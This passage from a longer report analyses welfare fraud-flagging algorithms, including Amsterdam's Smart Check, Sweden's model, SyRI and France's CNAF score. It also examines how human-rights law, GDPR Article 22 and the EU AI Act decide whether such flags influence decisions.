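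A random sample can also mislead if the agency guesses which errors are fraud. The Swedish agency estimated that parents wrongly received 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year from this benefit, 800 million of it through deliberate fraud. Its caseworkers had found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of randomly chosen applications. The agency then labelled every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating anyone's intentions. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud under this rule, but just over 6 per cent would have with a cut-off of four days.

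Warnings about the system go back to 2016, when a Swedish government committee described the practice as "citizen profiling", according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). The agency stopped using the model in 2025, seven years after the inspectorate's finding and during an inspection by the data protection authority. The authority closed the case in November because the risks had ended, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency said it had stopped in order to assess the model against the EU's new AI rules and had no plans to bring it back. The agency now receives absence records from employers, so it can use data matching instead.

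### Amsterdam tests its model and its staff

Amsterdam looked for bias in both its caseworkers and its software. The caseworkers chose which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to make that choice instead, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city later gave journalists the model and its test results, which Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes.

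Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which they had labelled as worth carrying out. Caseworkers, by contrast, flagged only about 7 per cent of people, Lighthouse Reports found. A model trained on such a sample expects trouble far too often. Suppose that its scores were accurate probabilities for a training set in which exactly half the cases deserved investigation, and that the true figure among applicants was 7 per cent. The city's cut-off was a score of 0.56. Converted to the real mix of applications, that means:

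odds in the training data = 0.56 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.27

odds among real applicants ≈ 1.27 × (7 ÷ 93) ≈ 0.096, a chance of about 9 per cent

So the model could have sent people to investigators when there was only a one in eleven chance that their application needed investigating. The city could have raised the cut-off, but it would have needed a random sample of applications to know by how much.

In 2022 the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases and more often wrongly picked Dutch nationals and women.

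Which group the model treated worse depended on the measure. Of its flags on Dutch nationals, 39.6 per cent were wrong, against 33.3 per cent of its flags on others. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. The developers gave less weight in training to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities. The gap almost closed, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

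In 2023 the city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of 800 men and 18.3 per cent of 800 women, the gap would fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The journalists also found a bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.

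Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. In the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have made this possible. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not make this comparison. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, fits the second account, because it describes the model labelling each application and an enforcement officer then checking the label. If that account is right, the city was comparing Smart Check with caseworkers' earlier results on other applications, which is weaker evidence that the two were equally good.

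In the same entry, the city said that the algorithm "only advises". One employee would confirm that an application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias. The entry still lists the model's supposed advantages, including selecting applications better than staff, although the pilot contradicted them.

In November 2023 the councillor responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000. He later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The project's manager had wanted another year to improve it. The city went back to having caseworkers select cases, a method it had found in its own tests to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls the return to caseworkers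 a decision in itself. The city promised a report on bias among staff but has postponed it several times.

### When a cleared case shows the check working

Agencies reply that wrong flags are a normal part of checking, because an official looks into the flagged case and the claimant keeps the money. Sweden's agency told journalists that wrongful selection is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* assures tenants that being selected does not mean anyone suspects them.

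This is a fair answer if the check takes the claimant little effort and payments continue until somebody finds an error. In the housing benefit pilot, a review took council staff 24 minutes on average. If tenants spend about as long on the form, 200,000 reviews that lead to no change are a modest burden for finding the 100,000 or so claims that needed one. The answer is weaker for a tenant who struggles with the form, since Test Valley suspends a claim if the review is not complete within a month. It fails for the workers in California whose payments stopped before anyone had checked, and for households in Telangana that lost their food.

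The invented agency rightly clears 1,520 people, but this is also no evidence that it was right about the other 480. An agency that points to its cleared cases is responding to complaints about needless checks, and it still has to answer complaints about false findings.

Clearing someone should also affect whether they are flagged again. Rotterdam cleared Pepita Ceelie in 2015, and its model selected her again in 2021. DWP's monthly housing benefit files rank a claim the same way whether or not a council has just found it correct. If an agency neither gives cleared people a break from checks nor uses their cases to correct the model, it will keep wrongly flagging the same people.

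Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator in Amsterdam, rejects the agencies' reply even though his city followed most of the recommended safeguards. He said that when investigators find no evidence of wrongdoing, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

### Figures that would settle the question

An agency could show how well it corrects its mistakes with a single ratio:

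correction rate = adverse decisions reversed ÷ adverse decisions that were wrong

The agency's records show how many wrong decisions it has reversed. Estimating how many it made requires an independent recheck of a random sample of adverse decisions, including those made because a claimant didn't respond. In the invented agency, 8 of 80 wrong decisions were reversed, a rate of 10 per cent. Michigan rechecked about 62,800 fraud findings, so it could have published such a figure, but few agencies have done anything similar without pressure from a court or the press. The time to reversal matters too, as the case of the tenant with £20,000 of arrears shows.

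The most useful figures for judging the flags are the hit rates among flagged cases and in a random control sample, reviewed by people who don't know which cases were flagged. The agency should publish both rates separately for men and women, for people born in the country and abroad, and for any other group it can identify. In Sweden, only the random sample made it possible to see that the model flagged too many women.

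Sweden's agency refused to release such figures because fraudsters might use them to avoid detection, but it did not explain how. It also refused to say how many people its model had flagged, and even withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports.

Agencies have a stronger objection, that random checks find fewer errors. If the invented agency moved 200 of its 2,000 checks from flagged claims to random ones, it would find about 370 errors a year instead of 400, and check about 30 more people whose claims had no errors. After five years it would have done 1,000 random checks, enough to estimate how many errors the model misses, provided that the model and the caseload had not changed much.

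## When does the law say a flag influences a decision?

Few agencies publish figures showing how much a flag matters, so European courts and lawmakers have had to define its influence without them. Under human rights law, influence depends on what a flag does to a person's private life. Under data protection law, it depends on how heavily an organisation relies on a score. Under the EU's AI Act, the source of the phrase "materially influencing", it depends mostly on what a system is for. A flag can therefore count as influential under one of these laws but not another.

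### A risk report with no legal effect

A coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued the Dutch State over SyRI in 2018, and The Hague District Court ruled in their favour in February 2020. The legislation defined a SyRI risk report as a finding that someone posed an increased risk of misusing public money or breaking tax or labour law. Agencies could not take enforcement action based on a report alone.

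The claimants argued that sending the report was already an automated decision. Staff removed some wrong flags before sending it, but the claimants did not regard this as meaningful human involvement. They thought the agencies' own assessment came too late to count. The State maintained that a report was not a decision.

The judges agreed with the State that SyRI was not meant to produce legal effects. But they found that a report had a similarly significant effect on the private life of the person it named, even if nobody ever investigated that person. They drew on guidelines from the EU's former data protection working party, under which an effect is significant if it is great or important enough to deserve attention. Such an effect might change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The ministry could keep a SyRI report for two years,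 the agencies in a project could use it for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask to see it.

This standard is easy to meet. In this part of the ruling, the judges relied on what could happen to a report and cited no evidence about how investigators treated the people named in one. The ruling is a good answer to the claim that a flag has no effect until an official acts on it, but it is not evidence that SyRI's reports swayed the officials who read them.

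The judges also left open whether a report was an automated decision under data protection law, though neither side disputed that SyRI profiled people, meaning that it used personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. They did not need to settle the question because they were applying Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life if the law provides for it and the interference is proportionate to its aim. The judges counted the effect of a risk report as part of the interference. They struck down the legislation because nobody outside government could see or verify how SyRI worked, so a more open system that produced the same reports might have survived.

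The judges also looked at what the legislation allowed. Ministers had described a simple decision tree that compared existing records, and denied that SyRI was self-learning. The judges accepted this as a working assumption but noted that the legislation left room for predictive and self-learning models. An agency that says its software only flags cases is usually also describing its current practice, which can change without anyone amending a law, as DWP's unrecorded change to its suspensions showed.

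### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may take them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. On the simplest reading, a benefits agency can avoid Article 22 by having an official take every decision.

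The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The judges ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had told them that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know the formula. SCHUFA knew it but would have had no duty to explain it.

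It is unclear how strongly a decision must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The legal scholar De Cooman describes the threshold as a lender basing its decision exclusively, or almost exclusively, on the score. On that reading, the ruling would not cover an official who gives the score a lot of weight but also reads the file.

The ruling also does not carry over directly to benefits, because an agency that selects claims by score makes two decisions about each person: whether to check the claim and what to do about the payment.

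The claim that a system only flags cases is strongest for the payment decision. DWP's caseworkers never see the score, so they cannot draw strongly on it. The Dutch reviewers knew that the claims reaching them had scored high, but they left about 27 per cent unchanged, whereas in SCHUFA a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In Michigan, software alone made most of the fraud findings, so those findings would count as automated even without the SCHUFA ruling.

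At many agencies, the ranking almost completely determines who gets checked. Article 22 should then apply to the flag if the check itself significantly affects the person. Being refused a loan plainly is a significant effect. Waiting an extra day for an advance probably is not, but going several months without childcare benefit would be. The same kind of score could therefore fall under Article 22 at one agency and outside it at another, depending on what the agency does to people while it checks them.

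Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling to a public body within weeks. The employment service had scored jobseekers' prospects and left the final decision to its advisers, and a lower court had held that this was enough to avoid Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment because the advisers' formal power to decide did not settle how far the score determined the result in practice.

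If Article 22 does apply to a benefits agency's flags, the agency can keep using the software if Parliament authorises it and people can give their side, contest the decision and have an official look at their case. The right to contest would matter most to people who are wrongly flagged and then cleared by a reviewer. British claimants may not benefit, because British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Britain left the EU.

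Penalties under the European rules can be severe. *Décisions automatisées*, a notice from CNIL, France's data protection authority, reports a fine of nearly €825 million on Uber over automated decisions. But Uber is a private company, and the main test case for a benefits agency is a French one that appears to be undecided.

### The French family benefits score

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, pays family, housing and low-income benefits through local offices. It has used an algorithm to target checks since the 2010s, according to the legal complaint against it, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English translation. Each month, the algorithm gives every recipient a score between 0 and 1, using data about the recipient and their relatives. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group leading the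 case, reports more than 13 million scores a month, based on data about more than 32 million people. Having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits raises a score.

CNAF (2026) describes the model as a decision aid that helps inspectors target the files most at risk of error. CNAF also selects files in other ways, for example when its computer systems or staff detect an inconsistency or an outside body reports one. Once an inspector opens a file, flagged or not, the check normally covers everything that can be checked, not just one benefit.

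Fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more had joined by January 2026, and the coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. In *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), the applicants' lawyer, answers CNAF's latest defence point by point. The brief is partisan, so its account of CNAF's position needs some caution, but it shows where the two sides disagree.

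CNAF argues that calculating a score is not a decision. In its view, only an administrative act counts as a decision, and the decision to open a check does not meet the conditions of Article 22. It adds that inspectors have no direct access to the scores. The applicants reply that "decision" has its own, broader meaning in EU law, and that after SCHUFA the score itself is the decision. They also think hiding the scores makes little difference, because inspectors receive lists of the highest-scoring files, sorted by score.

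The ruling depends largely on which step the judges treat as the decision. If it is the score, the decision is solely automated by definition, because no person takes part in calculating a score. If it is opening the check, CNAF can point to an inspector who opened it, and the judges would have to ask how much choice the inspector had in practice.

The best evidence on that comes from CNAF's own ethics committee. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting, quoted in the brief, inspectors check almost all files in the top 1 per cent of scores because their software sorts files by score. According to the brief, there were 254,158 score-led checks in 2021 among 13.66 million households, or about 1.9 per cent.

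On these figures, the top 1 per cent would be about 137,000 households. If inspectors checked all of them, about 117,000 checks would remain for the other 13.5 million households, a chance of less than 1 per cent each. A household in the top group would be more than 100 times as likely to face a score-led check as one outside it. This estimate is crude, since it combines figures from different years and scores change every month. But even if the true ratio were several times lower, it would be hard to deny that CNAF draws strongly on the score when it chooses whom to check.

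The sorted list is also a weaker safeguard than DWP's mixed pile, because an inspector who starts at the top of a list ranked by risk knows which files scored highest without seeing the scores.

The applicants also argue that CNAF can hardly deny that the score significantly affects its checks, since it built the score to direct them. If the score had no significant effect, the processing would serve no purpose, and data protection law forbids processing personal data beyond what the purpose requires. This argument supports the claim that the score affects who gets checked, but not the claim that being checked significantly affects the household. CNAF could consistently say that its score determines almost every check and that an ordinary check is a minor inconvenience. To decide whether a check significantly affects a household, the judges would need to know what checks involve, how long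 they last and how often payments stop.

The minutes of CNAF's ethics committee show that CNAF's advisers had already warned of a real risk that courts would reclassify the process as automated decision-making if they considered the score decisive, even with a person involved. The advisers also thought that CNAF would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

### Discrimination without a changed decision

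The French applicants have a second route that doesn't depend on the final decision. The test in discrimination law is whether someone was treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation. If selection for a check counts as less favourable treatment, the applicants don't have to show that the flag influenced the inspector's decision.

CNAF answers that its model uses household information that it needs anyway to calculate benefits. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh accepts that using a characteristic to work out someone's entitlement is not direct discrimination, but argues that using it to choose whom to check is different.

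In January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new version of its model, with an odds ratio for each input. An odds ratio above 1 raises the score. For example, an odds ratio of 2 would raise a score of 0.10 to about 0.18, because it doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9. The applicants say that some protected characteristics have odds ratios above 1, and that this is enough to prove direct discrimination. By the time of the brief, they had not received the code of the older version, which was in use when they brought the case.

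They also accuse CNAF of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In 2024, CNAF's statisticians compared households in the top 5 per cent of scores with all recipients and found that people on several benefits, including the minimum income benefit and the allowance for disabled children, were over-represented in the top group under both the old model and the new one. CNAF now argues that this study is not reliable or significant enough. People over-represented in the top 5 per cent are probably also checked more often, because the same inputs that push them into that group also push them to the top of it. The study does not show this directly, however, since inspectors check only about 1.9 per cent of households by score, fewer than two-fifths of those in the top 5 per cent.

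CNAF concedes that its targeting is designed in a way that falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones, although it falls less on households with no income. It adds that random checks or checks on the largest payments would also affect some groups more than others. This is a fair point about any selection method, but it is less persuasive for random checks, which give every household the same chance of being picked, than for checks on large payments.

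The coalition expected written arguments to close at the end of January 2026 and a hearing that spring, according to its statement, which the trade union Solidaires reproduced as *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### The AI Act and its exception

The AI Act permits "high-risk" systems but requires their providers to meet standards on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can guard against automation bias. Public bodies that use such a system must assess its impact on fundamental rights, and a person subject to a significant decision can ask what role the system played in it.

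Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A claim that a system only flags cases would have to rely on the exception in Article 6(3). Under it, a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets at least one of four conditions.

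Under Recital 53, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of that decision. The recital also gives examples of each condition.

| Condition | Examples in recital 53 | Could a fraud flag meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents, spotting duplicate applications | Only if it finds something like a duplicate and estimates nothing about the person |
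| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Improving the language of a drafted document | Hardly, since a flag starts a new examination |
| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review | Checking whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading | Perhaps, if it looks for officials' odd decisions and not for suspicious claimants |
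| It performs a task that prepares for an assessment | Indexing files, translating documents, linking data to other sources | This is an agency's best argument, especially for data matching |

But under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its influence on the decision. Profiling here has its GDPR meaning, which is the use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Scoring how likely a particular person's claim is to be fraudulent fits this definition well. DWP's distinction between scoring requests and scoring people would probably not help an agency in the EU, because a request comes from a person and the model scores it using that person's data.

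A system that uses a learned risk score would therefore still be high-risk even if the agency proved that its reviewers never follow the flag. Material influence can matter only for systems that do not profile, such as a program that compares a declared address with an official one.

The annex lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Its entry on public benefits has no such exclusion, though lawmakers could have included one.

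### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission has to explain how the classification works in practice, and it published a draft for consultation in May 2026. An example on its website describes almost exactly the arrangement that benefits agencies defend. In it, a system checks applications for a benefit such as sickness pay for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some of them, and a human case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent.

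The Commission classes this system as high-risk because flagging "determines whether applications are subject to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". The Commission does not consider whether the case handler sees the score, how often the handler disagrees with it, or whether the payment continues during the check.

The same reasoning applies in other examples. A system that scores people's likelihood of fraud to evaluate their eligibility for unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is one that decides which healthcare applications need an in-depth examination by an outside body, even if a case handler makes the decision to forward them. Systems that prioritize applications for income support are also high-risk, because they can influence whether and when the agency pays.

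The exempt systems are less involved in judging the claim. A program that transcribes an interview, summarises medical reports or translates an application can qualify for the exception if its output does not decide the matter and, for transcripts and summaries, the case handler can check it. A program that only recommends which office or official should handle an application is not on the list at all.

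The healthcare example suggests that the Commission would treat routing as high-risk when a model sends a request to a caseworker because it estimates that the request is likely to be false. An agency might argue that a fraud model such as DWP's advances model only determines which requests go to a caseworker, like the exempt program in the last example. But that program does not evaluate eligibility.

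The draft is more lenient about private insurers. Software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the insurance entry, because the entry covers assessing risks and setting prices. A fraud flag on a private health insurance claim might not be high-risk, even though a similar flag on a public sickness benefit would be.

### Objections to relying on the draft

An agency could object that the Commission reads the law too broadly. Recital 53 refers to the substance of a decision, and an extra day's wait or a request for a bank statement changes neither the substance nor the outcome if the official then pays in full. On this reading, delay is not material influence, even though it matters to claimants.

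The objection is somewhat persuasive for people whom a reviewer clears, but it fails for the two applicants described earlier who left the same bank account off their forms. Only one of them was flagged, and the flag changed the outcome. A lawyer for the agency might answer that the flag led to a decision but did not shape its substance. The recital leaves open which view is right.

The guidelines are also not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The flagging example could be changed or removed in a final version.

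Providers are also the first to assess their own systems. Market surveillance authorities supervise them, but a provider that believes its system is exempt can document its reasons and proceed. A benefits agency that builds its own model is both the provider and the user, so it would be the first to judge a flag-only claim that benefits it.

The draft does limit what an agency can achieve through wording, because a system's intended purpose depends on its instructions, promotional material and technical documents taken together. A statement that high-risk uses are excluded does not help if the rest of the material contradicts it. An agency would find it awkward to tell a regulator that a model performs a minor preparatory task if it has told its finance ministry how much the model will save on wrong payments.

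Many flagging systems may not even count as AI under the Act, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. That would probably exclude most of the hand-written rules and simple data matches that agencies use, including HMRC's comparison of child benefit records with airline data.

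Some statistical models may also fall outside the Act. Odds ratios like those CNAF published are typical of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from several inputs. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some uses of that method. CNAF's model seems unlikely to qualify for this exclusion because it exists to predict which households' files contain errors, but an agency could be expected to claim it.

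The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

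The draft guidelines give public authorities even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring the high-risk systems they already use into compliance. A fraud model in use today could run for more than three and a half years before it has to meet the requirements, unless the agency significantly changes its design.

### The tests applied

Of the fraud detection systems discussed so far, only the Dutch, French and Swedish ones are in the EU, and no court has applied all three laws to any of them. The table shows how the laws would apply to the main systems if each had operated in the EU after all the rules took effect. Apart from the SyRI ruling, the answers are estimates of what a court or regulator would probably decide.

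| System | Does the flag significantly affect private life? | Would Article 22 apply to the flag or what followed? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit model | Very likely. New claimants waited months for money, and scores reached other investigations | Likely for new claimants, because the score chose whose payments had to wait | Yes. It learned from past cases and profiled people |
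| SyRI | Yes, as the court found | Open. The court did not decide | Yes if it was AI, which is uncertain because the State kept the model secret |
| Rotterdam risk score | Very likely. It led to home visits and long investigations | Likely, since the ranking largely determined whom the city investigated | Yes |
| Universal Credit advances model | Arguable. The typical sound request waits one extra day | Doubtful for that applicant, stronger for anyone who waits for weeks | Yes |
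| Targeted Case Review | Arguable. Claimants have to send evidence, and DWP may suspend them if they do not | Uncertain. Rules pick the claims, but an agent looks at each one before contacting the claimant | Probably not while people write the rules. Yes for the AI model in testing |
| Robodebt | Yes. People received false debts | Yes for debts that the online system issued by itself | Probably not, because averaging is simple arithmetic |
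| MiDAS | Yes. People received false findings of fraud | Yes for the findings made by software alone | Probably not, if it only followed fixed rules |
| Samagra Vedika | Yes. Households lost subsidised food | Depends on what officials checked before cancelling a card | Uncertain. It depends on how the system links records |
| French family benefits score | Likely, if a court follows the SyRI reasoning | Before the Conseil d'État | Very likely, unless its statistical method falls outside the definition of AI |

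Robodebt and MiDAS did the most to remove people from the process, yet they are among the systems most likely to fall outside the AI Act. Their software treated missing replies as evidence, so it could do harm without learning or predicting anything. Article 22 of the GDPR would fit them much better, at least where no official took part. It would fit the first stage of Robodebt less well, because compliance officers handled that stage themselves.

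Whether the AI Act covers a programme depends heavily on the technique it uses, as Targeted Case Review shows. If DWP were in the EU, the programme would probably fall outside the Act with its current hand-written selection rules, but would be high-risk if DWP replaced them with the model it is testing. Either way, the claimant would get the same message, the same two weeks to reply and the same telephone interview.
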